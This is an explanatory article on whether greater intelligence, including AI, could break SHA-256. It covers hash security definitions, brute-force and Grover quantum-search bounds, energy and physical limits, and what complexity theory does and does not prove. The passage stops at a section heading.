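# Can more intelligence break SHA-256? Computational hardness as a limit on AI attacks against cryptography

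## What a hash function does and what counts as breaking it

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256 is one of the most widely used, and one of seven in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its digests are 256 bits (zeros and ones) long, usually written as 64 characters in base 16. Digital signatures, software updates, stored passwords and Bitcoin all rely on hash functions. Whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could break SHA-256 depends partly on what "break" means, which cryptographers define in several exact ways.

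An example from Analyze Math's *Hash Functions in Cybersecurity* shows the SHA-256 digests of one word in two spellings:

- Hello: `185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969`
- hello: `2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

In the usual text encoding, a capital H and a small h differ by a single bit. The two digests differ in 125 of their 256 bits, close to the average of one half that Wolfram, the software company, gives as the mark of the "avalanche effect". The digests alone give no hint that the inputs were nearly identical. Yet the procedure involves no chance, so the same input gives the same digest on every computer. Anyone can run it because there is no secret key.

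This makes a digest useful as a fingerprint. Two people who each hold a copy of a 1 GB document can compare 256 bits instead of eight billion, which is the opening example in *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook on computer security. Someone who signs a contract digitally signs its digest, because signing is slow and, as Aalto University's *Cryptographic hash functions* explains, hashing reduces the amount of data to process. A website can store digests of its users' passwords, then hash what a visitor types at login and compare the result with the stored digest. This is the main illustration in Sanderson and Way's *How secure is 256 bit security?* (2017). Each block of transactions in Bitcoin's shared ledger contains the digest of the previous block's header, so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed.

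### Hashing is not encryption

A hash can't be decrypted, because a hash function has no key and no inverse. Encryption scrambles a message so that someone with the right key can get it back. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) defines a block cipher, the standard tool for bulk encryption, as an invertible algorithm that uses a secret key and gives an output block as long as the input block. SHA-256 reduces even a film or a whole operating system to a 32-byte digest, losing most of the information. An attacker who wants to "reverse" a digest has to search for some input that produces it.

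Encryption is either symmetric, where both sides share one secret key, or public-key, where each user has a mathematically related pair of keys, one private and one public. The private key creates a signature, and anyone with the public key can check it but cannot sign with that key. *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets* (Krzyzanowski, 2026) explains that public software distribution needs public-key cryptography because, if every installed copy contained the same secret key, a thief who extracted it from one copy could forge updates for all the others.

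Lecture notes from the University of South Australia list hash functions among the symmetric tools, as is usual, even though they have no key. Designers build hash functions and symmetric ciphers in much the same way, by repeating simple scrambling operations many times. Public-key systems rest on structured mathematical problems, so a discovery that breaks one of them may not affect SHA-256.

### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

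H(x) denotes the digest of an input x. Cryptographers distinguish three attacks by what the attacker starts with and what counts as success.

| Attack | The attacker starts with | The attacker must find |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage | a digest y | any input x with H(x) = y |
| Second preimage | an input x | a different input x′ with H(x′) = H(x) |
| Collision | only the function | any two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′) |

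Short definitions like these leave some gaps, which Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* fills with seven formal versions. In the usual formal test for preimages, a referee picks a message at random from all messages of some length, hashes it, and gives the attacker the digest. The attacker wins by returning any message with that digest, even if it is not the one the referee picked. A hash function can pass this test and still not protect a password such as a pet's name, because the password is not random and a thief can recover it by trying a list of common names.

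A thief who has stolen a website's table of password digests could use a preimage attack to find, for each digest, a string that hashes to it. If the site checks passwords only by comparing digests, the thief can log in with that string even if it is not the password the user chose.

An attacker who could find second preimages could replace genuine software with a malicious version. Suppose the developers of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, print the SHA-256 digest of their installation disk image in a newspaper. Users can hash the image they download and compare the result with the printed digest. To pass this check, the attacker needs a malicious image with the same digest as the genuine one, whose contents the attacker did not choose. The same attack could transfer an existing signature from one document to another, because the signature covers only the digest.

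In a collision attack, the forger writes both contracts, one that the victim is happy to sign and one that the victim would never sign, and adjusts them until their digests match. The victim signs the harmless one, and the signature is equally valid on the other. This attack takes more preparation and some access to the victim, and it doesn't work against a file that the forger had no part in writing. But the freedom to adjust both contracts makes collisions much easier to find, and collisions discredited the older functions MD5 and SHA-1.

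Some of these attacks also make others possible. Anyone who can find second preimages can find collisions, because running the attack on any message x gives a different message x′ with the same digest. A method for finding preimages also gives collisions, as long as the function shrinks its input a lot. An attacker can hash a random 512-bit message and then look for a preimage of the digest. On average, about 2^256 messages of that length share each digest, so the preimage will almost certainly differ from the original message. Rogaway and Shrimpton's theorem sets the allowance for exceptions at 2^−256 in this case. Collision resistance should therefore fail first, which makes it the property to watch. But a way to find collisions does not necessarily give preimages, so it need not help anyone recover a password.

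### Collisions exist, and nobody has one

SHA-256 accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits. There are about 2^(2^64) such messages but only 2^256 digests, roughly 10^77, so each digest belongs to 2^(2^64 − 256) messages on average. No design could avoid shared digests, because a function that maps a large set into a smaller one must send some inputs to the same output. Still, nobody has published two different messages with the same SHA-256 digest.

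Rogaway and Shrimpton point out that for any fixed hash function with more inputs than outputs, there is a fast program that outputs a collision. The program just prints two particular messages that collide, but nobody knows which two messages to put in it. Collision resistance therefore can't be defined as the absence of such a program.

"SHA-256 is collision resistant" is a statement about what anyone knows how to do. Berkeley's CS 161 textbook uses "infeasible" to mean that there is no known way to do something with a realistic amount of computing power. Such a statement can be true for decades and then become false when someone has a good idea, so it is reasonable to worry about an attacker's intelligence.

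### What n-bit security means

Cryptographers measure a hash function's resistance by the work the best known attack requires. If that attack takes about 2^n computations of the hash function, the function has n-bit security against it. Each additional bit doubles the work, so 256-bit security takes 2^128 times as much work to break as 128-bit security.

NIST's *Hash Functions* lists SHA-256 at 256 bits of security against preimage attacks and 128 bits against collision attacks. In a preimage attack, the attacker must find an input that produces one given digest, and each try has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of success. A collision attack only requires two different inputs with the same digest. Each new digest can match any earlier one, so the expected work falls to about 2^128 hash computations. Collision security in bits is generally half the digest length, even for a flawless hash function.

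A hash function's security strength depends on how it is used. Dang takes it to be the strength of the weakest property the application needs. Digital signatures need collision resistance, so SHA-256 gives them 128 bits of security. A better attack can lower these expected strengths. SHA-1 has 160-bit digests and should offer 80 bits of collision resistance, but NIST now lists it at less than 80.

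### How SHA-256 processes a long message

SHA-256 can hash a file of any practical size because the procedure in the NIST standard works through the file one block at a time and keeps only a 256-bit running value.

1. Pad the message. Add a single 1 bit, then as many zeros as necessary, then the length of the original message as a 64-bit number, so that the total is a multiple of 512 bits. The text "abc" is 24 bits long, and it receives the 1 bit, 423 zeros and the 64-bit length, which makes exactly one block of 512.
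2. Cut the result into 512-bit blocks, M1, M2 and so on up to the last, MN.
3. Set the running value to a fixed starting value, V0. It comes from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers, a public rule that leaves the designers little room to plant a number of their own choosing.
4. Feed the running value and the next block into a compression function f, which mixes these 768 bits in 64 steps and returns a new running value of 256 bits. In symbols, Vi = f(Vi−1, Mi).
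5. After the last block, VN is the digest.

Hashing a one-gibibyte file (2^33 bits) applies f about 17 million times. Changing one bit near the beginning alters the running value from there on, and so changes the digest.

This chained design, called the Merkle–Damgård construction, is attractive because if nobody can find a collision in f, nobody can find one in the whole function. If two different messages have the same digest, the last use of f in each gives the same output. If the inputs to f differ there, they are a collision in f. If they are the same, the running values one block earlier were also the same, and the same reasoning applies to the previous use of f. The last block contains the message length, so in this case the two messages have the same number of blocks. Since they differ somewhere, stepping back block by block must reach a use of f where the inputs differ but the outputs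 match. Black, Rogaway and Shrimpton use this link to carry collision resistance from the compression function to the full hash in twelve designs. The link is also why cryptanalysts spend most of their effort on the compression function and its 64 steps.

Even with a perfect f, chaining produces a function that does not behave in every respect like an ideal hash function, an imaginary function whose outputs are random and can be learned only by querying it. *Salvaging Merkle-Damgård for Practical Applications* (Dodis, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2009) starts from this defect. One consequence is that second preimages of very long files are easier to find than they would be with an ideal function. Hashing such a file produces millions of running values, and each additional block gives the attacker another value to target. An attacker who can make a forged beginning reach any one of these values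 can attach the rest of the genuine file, given a further trick to make the lengths match.

NIST derives a strength of 256 − L bits from an attack of this kind that John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier published in 2005, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message. The strength is 232 bits for the one-gibibyte file, where L is 24, and 201 bits for the longest message the standard allows. Both figures are far above the 128 bits that protect against collisions, so this attack is still much harder than finding a collision.

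### Three routes for an attacker

Brute force means trying candidates without using the function's inner structure. Sanderson and Way describe repeated guessing as the best method believed to exist for finding SHA-256 preimages. When the input is random, intelligence doesn't improve a guess's chance of being right. A more intelligent attacker might have better chips, or more of them, so the question is whether any amount of hardware could get through a number of guesses like 2^128.

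**Finding a shortcut.** A shortcut attack exploits the function's structure to take less work than brute force. Cryptographers count this as a break even when the saving is useless in practice, so a preimage attack needing 2^250 operations would count although it would endanger nobody. Dang wrote in 2012 that no shortcuts to preimages were known for any hash function in NIST's standard. An attacker needs insight to find a shortcut. It is uncertain whether a practical one exists and, if it does, whether human cryptanalysts have missed it for lack of intelligence or for some other reason.

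**Going around the function.** An attacker can also look for a weakness in the system around SHA-256. If Ubuntu's developers publish their digest on a web page that the attacker controls, the attacker can replace the disk, hash the replacement, and post the new digest without finding a second preimage. This takes almost no effort because, as Krzyzanowski stresses, hashing requires no secret. Passwords may be easy to guess, programmers may use the function for a job it does not suit, and a chip may leak what it is computing through its timing or power use. NIST warns that conforming to the standard does not make a particular implementation secure. The threat from this route depends on how many such weaknesses real systems contain and how much faster than people an AI could find them, and hardly at all on the strength of the mathematics.

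## How many guesses brute force needs and what they cost

Mathematicians can prove a limit on brute force that applies to every attacker, however intelligent, but the proof concerns an ideal hash function, not SHA-256 itself. *One-Way Hash Functions* (Devadas, 2026) describes the ideal function as a procedure with a coin and a table. Given a new input, it flips the coin once for each bit of the digest, returns the resulting string, and records the input and digest in the table. Given an input it has seen before, it returns the digest already in the table. Each input an attacker submits counts as one query.

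### Why no strategy beats chance

Suppose the attacker wants an input whose digest is a particular n-bit value y. Each new query has exactly 1 chance in 2^n of returning y, even if the attacker calculates for a thousand years between queries and bases each choice on all the answers so far. The coin flips that determine an input's digest happen only after the attacker submits it, so earlier answers carry no information about the digest of a new input. Repeating an old query just returns the same digest.

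The chance that at least one of q queries succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances:

P(preimage within q queries) ≤ q / 2^n

The exact probability of success with q different inputs is 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^q. This is slightly less than the sum, q × 2^−n, because more than one query may hit y. If the attacker also makes a final guess without querying it, q becomes q + 1 in the formula. For a 256-bit digest, a 50% chance of success takes about 0.69 × 2^256 queries.

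The argument limits only the number of queries. An attacker with unlimited memory and computing time between queries has the same chance of success per query as one who picks inputs at random.

Having more targets reduces the expected work. If a thief holds t stolen digests and needs an input that matches any one of them, each query succeeds with probability t/2^n. With four billion digests (about 2^32), the expected work falls from 2^256 queries to 2^224. Knowing that the input is a common password reduces the work far more.

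### The birthday calculation

For collisions, the chance of success rises with every query. Before query number i, the attacker has seen at most i − 1 different digests, so that query completes a collision with probability at most (i − 1)/2^n. Adding up 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (q − 1) gives q(q − 1)/2, which is the number of pairs among q digests. Therefore

P(collision within q queries) ≤ q(q − 1) / 2^(n+1)

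or roughly q²/2^(n+1). The choice of inputs again makes no difference. The lecture notes *The Birthday Problem* prove this ceiling together with a floor, 1 − e^(−q(q−1)/2^(n+1)), so an attacker who makes the queries can count on succeeding at about this rate. The name comes from a familiar puzzle: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday.

For example, an 8-bit digest has 256 possible values. The second message avoids colliding with the first with probability 255/256, the third avoids the first two with probability 254/256, and so on up to the twentieth, which avoids the other nineteen with probability 237/256. Multiplying these nineteen fractions gives 0.467, so twenty messages contain a collision with a probability of about 53%. The two formulas give bounds of 52% and 74%. By contrast, an attacker who wants a preimage of one given 8-bit digest needs 178 queries for an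 even chance.

2^128 queries produce nearly 2^255 pairs of digests, and each pair matches with probability 2^−256 because SHA-256 digests are 256 bits long. The chance of a collision is then about 39%, and 1.18 × 2^128 queries raise it to 50%. Hashing a digest, hashing the result, and so on produces a chain that must eventually repeat a digest, and the point where it first does so almost always gives two different inputs with the same digest. Standard methods find that point with very little memory, so the attacker doesn't have to store all the digests.

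### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the attacker can only query the function. SHA-256 doesn't meet this condition, because NIST publishes all 64 of its steps and its outputs aren't chosen at random. The lecture slides *Random Oracles* point out that saying a function's output "looks random" has no strict meaning when the adversary knows everything about the function. Cryptographers who use the ideal function therefore prove their designs secure with it, replace it with a real hash function, and, according to the slides, hope the designs remain secure.

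Reading a function's code can make guessing unnecessary. For example, if a function multiplies its input by 3 and keeps the last 256 bits, anyone who knows the rule can undo it for any output with a single calculation. Zalka (1997) notes in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that analyzing the algorithm behind a function will often lead quickly to the wanted input. The paper's limits apply to someone who knows no better method than evaluating the function repeatedly.

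So 2^256 and 2^128 are the prices of attacking SHA-256 without using its structure. Nobody has proved that its structure offers no cheaper way.

### Grover's quantum search

A quantum computer changes the number of guesses needed, but the attack is still brute force. It stores information in qubits, and a register of 256 qubits can hold a superposition of all 2^256 possible inputs. Each input in the superposition has an amplitude, a number that can be negative. Reading the register produces one input, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, reading the register is no better than a random guess.

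Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm raises the probability of the right input before the quantum state is measured. With N possible inputs, one of which gives the target digest, it works as follows.

1. Prepare the equal superposition, in which every input has amplitude 1/√N.
2. Evaluate the hash function on the whole superposition and flip the sign of the amplitude wherever the digest is the wanted one.
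3. Reflect every amplitude about the average. The marked input now lies about 2/√N below the average, so the reflection carries it the same distance above, to about 3/√N. The others hardly move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, then read the register.

Each round adds about 2/√N to the marked amplitude, so after k rounds the amplitude is about 2k/√N and the chance of success is about 4k²/N, as long as k is small. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) compares this with the k/N chance that an ordinary computer achieves with k queries. Because the quantum chance grows with the square of k, the search needs far fewer queries, but this only halves the exponent in the number of queries.

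With an 8-bit digest and one matching input among 256, twelve rounds of Grover's algorithm succeed with a probability above 99.9%. Continuing to 25 rounds lowers that probability to about 0.2%, because the matching input's amplitude has passed its peak. For a search among 2^256 inputs, the best number of rounds is about 2.7 × 10^38, slightly below 2^128.

No quantum algorithm that only queries the function can do better than Grover's. The proof compares two runs of the same quantum program, one in which the function marks a single unknown input y and one in which it marks nothing. Both runs start in the same state, and only the queries can make their states differ. The difference a query makes depends on the amplitude the program has placed on y, and since the program has no information about y, it has to spread its amplitude over N candidates. Zalka sums the squared distance between the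 two states after T queries over all N possible positions of y and shows that the total is at most 4T². Identifying y with certainty requires a total of about 2N, so T must be at least about √(N/2), or 0.71√N. Grover's algorithm uses about 0.79√N. Zalka closed this gap with a sharper version of the argument, which shows that for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N, Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible chance of success.

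An AI therefore can't design a better quantum algorithm that treats the function as a black box. Bennett and colleagues stress that their result excludes only methods of this kind. To do better, the AI would have to exploit the function's internal structure, as Shor's algorithm exploits the mathematical structure of public-key systems.

A quantum search for collisions needs even fewer evaluations. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) gives the number as proportional to the cube root of N, which is about 2^85 for a 256-bit digest, compared with 2^128 for an ordinary search. But the known method first stores about 2^85 digests, then uses Grover's search to look for another message that matches any of them. The stored digests alone would fill about 10^27 bytes, and the quantum computer would have to look them up in superposition. An attacker who could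 afford that much storage could buy ordinary hashing chips instead. Even if a chip cost a million times as much as the storage for one digest, the same money would buy 2^65 chips. Each chip would need to do only 2^63 computations, while the quantum computer would still have to do 2^85 evaluations one after another.

### Why more quantum computers help so little

Each round of Grover's algorithm starts from the amplitudes that the previous round produced, so the 2^128 evaluations for a preimage have to run in sequence. Dividing the search among many machines shortens each machine's sequence but loses most of the quantum advantage.

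Valsorda's *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* compares splitting an ordinary key search across many machines with splitting a quantum one. An ordinary processor that tests one 64-bit key every 5 nanoseconds takes about 3,000 years to try them all. Splitting the search among 65,536 processors cuts this to 16 days, and the total number of trials stays at 2^64. A single quantum computer needs about 2^64 rounds to search for a 128-bit key. If 65,536 quantum computers split that search, each has 2^112 candidates and needs about 2^56 rounds. The search is only 256 times faster with 65,536 times the hardware, and the total work grows from 2^64 to 2^72 rounds.

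Zalka proved that no arrangement avoids this loss. Using S quantum computers speeds up the search by a factor of at most √S, even if they share quantum states. Improvements since then have been small. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) presents a hybrid parallel scheme that improves on an established one only by terms that become negligible for large searches.

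Each evaluation also takes a lot of computing resources. *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks* (Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues, 2016) presents a complete circuit for the attack. A quantum computer can't discard intermediate results without spoiling the superposition, so each round has to compute SHA-256, check the digest, and run the computation backwards to clean up. The circuit uses 2,402 logical qubits, which are qubits kept stable by error correction. Each one consists of thousands of physical qubits, so the circuit needs about 14 million physical qubits. Another 3,600 logical qubits prepare special states for the most demanding operations.

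Amy and colleagues measured the attack's running time in cycles of the surface code, a leading method of error correction. The attack takes 2^153.8 cycles, so one machine would need about 10^32 years at their assumed 200 nanoseconds a cycle. Multiplying the cycles by the number of logical qubits gives a total of 2^166.4 logical-qubit-cycles, about 275 billion times the 2^128 that a simple count of queries suggests. For a rough comparison with ordinary computing, they treat one logical-qubit-cycle as equivalent to one ordinary hash computation, because ordinary chips must work constantly to correct the errors.

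To finish sooner, the attacker has to pay for parallel machines. NIST models this by capping an attack at 2^40, 2^64 or 2^96 gates (basic operations) run in sequence. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) gives the corresponding times as roughly a year, a decade and a millennium. The largest cap assumes extraordinary hardware, since running 2^96 gates in a millennium allows less than a billionth of a nanosecond per gate.

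*Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) applies the same three numbers to the SHA-256 circuit of Amy and colleagues, using a computer-checked derivation that starts from Zalka's limit. Its caps count surface-code cycles. A gate takes many cycles, so these caps are stricter than NIST's and require more machines. The times in the table assume 200 nanoseconds per cycle.

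| Longest run allowed | Time | Machines needed | Total cost (logical qubits × cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 cycles | 2.5 days | 2^227.6 | 2^280.2 |
| 2^64 cycles | 117,000 years | 2^179.6 | 2^256.2 |
| 2^96 cycles | 500 trillion years | 2^115.6 | 2^224.2 |

On the cost scale of Amy and colleagues, a quantum attack that must finish within about 100,000 years costs at least as much as 2^256 ordinary guesses. The quantum advantage disappears at that limit because ordinary guessing, unlike quantum search, loses no efficiency when an attacker spreads it over more machines. The scale is crude, and more efficient error correction would shorten the break-even time, but that time would have to fall from about 100,000 years to within a human lifetime to matter to anyone alive today.

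This explains a disagreement about how to describe the quantum threat. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an evaluation of the risk to Bitcoin and Ethereum, gives the usual summary that Grover's algorithm cuts SHA-256's preimage security from 256 bits to about 128. Valsorda considers it a misconception that quantum computers halve the security of symmetric keys, and quotes NIST's view that Grover's algorithm will probably give little or no advantage against the cipher AES. The 128-bit figure is right for the number of evaluations in one unbroken run, but far too low as an estimate of the total computation needed to finish an attack within a lifetime.

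Karagiannis examined parallel versions of Grover's algorithm that Shirobokov and colleagues had found with an AI-guided search. When there is a single target, as in a preimage attack on one digest, these versions only match the best earlier methods. When there are several targets, the best version finds one of them in fewer rounds by a factor of 1.22, an advantage of at most 0.57 bits if running time is capped. The AI-guided search could not have gained much more, because Zalka's limit fixes how the work grows and leaves only constant factors to improve.

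Dallaire-Demers estimated the hardware needed to find a preimage of a double SHA-256 hash within ten minutes. A 50% chance of success would require between 10^75 and 10^76 physical qubits. Even if each qubit used only a thousandth of a watt, which is very optimistic, together they would need more power than any known source in the universe produces.

### What the guesses cost today

Bitcoin mining is a useful yardstick for ordinary guessing because miners already do it on a vast scale. A miner hashes slightly different versions of a block header until a digest falls below a threshold. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports a network rate from 27 November 2026 of 1,038.6 exahashes per second, or about 1.04 × 10^21 hashes per second. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) gives a similar 30-day average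 for late October. Each of these hashes applies SHA-256 twice, so counting it as one guess understates the network's capacity by a factor of about two.

Dallaire-Demers lists the Antminer S21, a recent mining machine, as using about 17.5 joules per trillion hashes. At 10^21 hashes a second, that is 17.5 gigawatts, close to the 15 gigawatts Dallaire-Demers gives for the whole network. The table applies these figures to a collision search (2^128 guesses) and a preimage search (2^256 guesses).

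| | 2^128 guesses | 2^256 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number in decimal | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| Time at 10^21 guesses a second | 11 billion years | 3.7 × 10^48 years |
| Energy at 17.5 joules per trillion | 6 × 10^27 joules | 2 × 10^66 joules |
| The same, as output of the Sun | 16 seconds | 1.7 × 10^32 years |

Eleven billion years is somewhat less than the age of the universe. An article on the cipher AES, *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*, estimates that the Bitcoin network would need about 9 billion years to make the same number of guesses. The electricity would cost about 80 quintillion dollars at five cents a kilowatt-hour, several hundred thousand times the world's yearly economic output.

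Sanderson and Way illustrate the larger number by imagining that half the people on Earth have four billion fast computers each, that a galaxy contains four billion copies of this Earth, and that there are four billion such galaxies. If all these computers ran for 507 billion years, they would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of finding a preimage.

An attacker might hope to be lucky early. The query bounds give the odds. In one year the Bitcoin network makes about 3 × 10^28 guesses, so its chance of hitting one given digest would be about 3 in 10^49. Its chance of producing a collision would be about 4 in 10^21, which is far better and still hopeless. Because the chance of a collision grows with the square of the number of guesses, an attacker with ten times the hardware would have a hundred times the chance in the same year. (Miners couldn't simply switch to such an attack, since their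 chips do nothing but mine.)

But hardware improves, and a more capable AI might help brute force by designing more efficient chips or running an economy that can afford more of them. Sanderson and Way put the Bitcoin network at about 10^20 hashes a second in 2021, so it has grown roughly tenfold in five years. If it kept up that pace, in about 50 years it could make 2^128 guesses in a single year, and signatures on land titles or treaties may need to stay secure for longer than that.

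The energy supply would stop such growth long before then, unless chips became much more efficient. At today's 17.5 joules per trillion hashes, making 2^128 guesses in a year would take about 2 × 10^20 watts, roughly a thousand times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips have become more efficient, and physics determines how much further they can improve. Dallaire-Demers gives about 80 joules per trillion hashes for the older Antminer S9 and 29.5 for the S19.

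### What physics permits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Whenever a computer resets a bit without keeping a record of its old value, it must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A colder computer can erase bits with less energy, but cooling it below the temperature of its surroundings also takes energy. A natural lower limit for T is therefore about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. At that temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^−23 joules.

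A perfect machine that erases just one bit per guess would need about 3 × 10^54 joules to make 2^256 guesses. The Sun would take 2.5 × 10^20 years to give out that much energy, and it will not last for even a ten-billionth of that time. Popular accounts of 256-bit security often end here, with the conclusion that thermodynamics forbids brute force.

For 2^128 guesses, however, the same calculation gives 8.8 × 10^15 joules, which a modest power station of 280 megawatts produces in a year. Even at room temperature, the minimum is only about two years' consumption by the present Bitcoin network. Landauer's limit therefore rules out a brute-force preimage search by conventional computers, but not a collision search.

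One erasure per guess is a very generous assumption. In the circuit that Dallaire-Demers describes, the core of SHA-256 takes 600 additions of 32-bit numbers per block, so an ordinary chip overwrites tens of thousands of bits per guess. At 20,000 erasures per guess and 2.7 kelvin, the minimum energy for 2^128 guesses rises to about 2 × 10^20 joules, or roughly a third of the energy the whole world uses in a year. Supplying that much would be ruinously expensive but physically possible. Present machines are far less efficient, and an S21 uses about six billion times the minimum energy of one room-temperature erasure for each guess. This engineering gap and the cost of building the machines keep collisions out of reach of brute force.

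The argument against 2^256 guesses also has a gap, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer need not erase any. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly, by keeping its intermediate results and then undoing them step by step. A reversible machine could hash a candidate, compare the digest with its target, run the hash backwards to clear its memory, and move on to the next candidate. In principle, it could produce arbitrarily little heat if it ran slowly enough. Grover's algorithm already uses a reversible SHA-256 of this kind. However, real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information about it, so Landauer's limit applies again. Nobody has built a reversible computer that comes close to a useful rate of hashing.

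Even a computer that wastes no heat has a speed limit. Margolus and Levitin used quantum mechanics to prove that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. The system has to contain this energy but, as Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe*, doesn't have to use it up. Lloyd applies the limit to all the matter in the observable universe, over all the time since the Big Bang, and finds that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits.

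Since 2^256 is only about 10^77, this limit allows about 10^43 operations for every possible guess. Each hash takes tens of thousands of elementary operations, so the limit is still more than 10^38 times what a complete search needs. By the same formula, a kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if all its mass served as energy for computing. At that rate, a computer with about twice the mass of the Moon could make 2^256 guesses in a year, at 20,000 operations each.

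The known laws of physics don't forbid a brute-force preimage search. But that computer would have to convert all of its mass into energy for computation, perform useful operations at the maximum rate the theorem allows, and remove its errors without melting. No known design can do any of these things. An attacker able to build one would have technology so far beyond ours that it would raise larger concerns than the security of SHA-256.

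## What complexity theory proves about SHA-256 and what it leaves open

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that SHA-256 is safe from any intelligence, because SHA-256 has to be hard to invert for almost every digest and at one particular size, and P ≠ NP guarantees neither. Many people nevertheless argue that P ≠ NP makes some problems far harder to solve than to check, and that because anyone can check a preimage with one hash computation, no mind or machine can find one efficiently. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* makes a strong case of this kind, presenting hard problems as the material for boxes "that no intelligence can escape" and cryptography as the model to follow. The essay concedes that P ≠ NP has not been proved.

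### P versus NP in December 2026

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time, which means at most about n^k steps for a question n bits long, for some fixed k. NP is the class of questions for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Does any 400-bit message that begins with 1011 have this digest?" is in NP, because one hash computation checks any proposed message. Every question in P is also in NP. Theorists have asked since 1971 whether the two classes are the same, and most believe they are not.

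The hardest questions in NP are the NP-complete ones. A polynomial-time program for any one of them would yield polynomial-time programs for everything in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no NP-complete question has such a program. But NP also contains easy questions, and nobody has shown that inverting functions like SHA-256 is NP-complete, so inverting them could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related questions in the previous month. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this doesn't settle P versus NP. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than circuits that work on bits, so a limit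 on the first kind need not apply to the second. Fortnow judges that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

Other theorists changed their minds that week. OpenAI had also proved that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n^2.25 and no more slowly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected a lower bound above n^2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote him as now feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, admits in its post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that such a bound might be proved.

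*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to resolve P versus NP that began on 22 November. AI agents work on the problem on a website, and the proof checker Lean tests every claim. After about twenty hours, the agents had 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims but had not resolved the problem.

AI has also overturned a trusted belief about the hardness of 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Fortnow stresses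 in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, and does not come close to showing that P = NP.

### Hard cases and typical cases

P ≠ NP is a worst-case statement. It means that every polynomial-time program fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem, but those instances could be rare. A hash function needs hardness on average, for randomly chosen inputs.

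A function can be hard to invert in the worst case but easy to invert on average. For example, a function could scramble any input that begins with twenty zero bits in a way that is very hard to reverse, and return every other input unchanged. Only about one random input in a million begins with twenty zero bits, and an attacker can read any other input directly from the output.

Real NP-complete problems can also often be solved or closely approximated in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that logistics companies routinely plan routes even though the traveling salesman problem is intractable in the worst case, and that people have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million cities, a solution within 0.05% of the best possible was available by 2007. Approximation doesn't help against a hash function, since a message whose digest matches the target in 250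 of 256 bits won't pass a login check. Still, NP-completeness alone would not protect a password. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow describes a world that already has most of the benefits of P = NP, through AI and better algorithms, while its cryptography remains unbroken.

Theorists would like to prove that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness, so that P ≠ NP would be enough for cryptography. No such proof is known for NP-complete problems. One natural type of proof would use a program that solves a worst-case instance by preparing a batch of random-looking instances in advance and handing them to a solver that works only on average. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2003 that this type of proof can't work for NP-complete problems unless another widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

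### Growth rates and a function that does not grow

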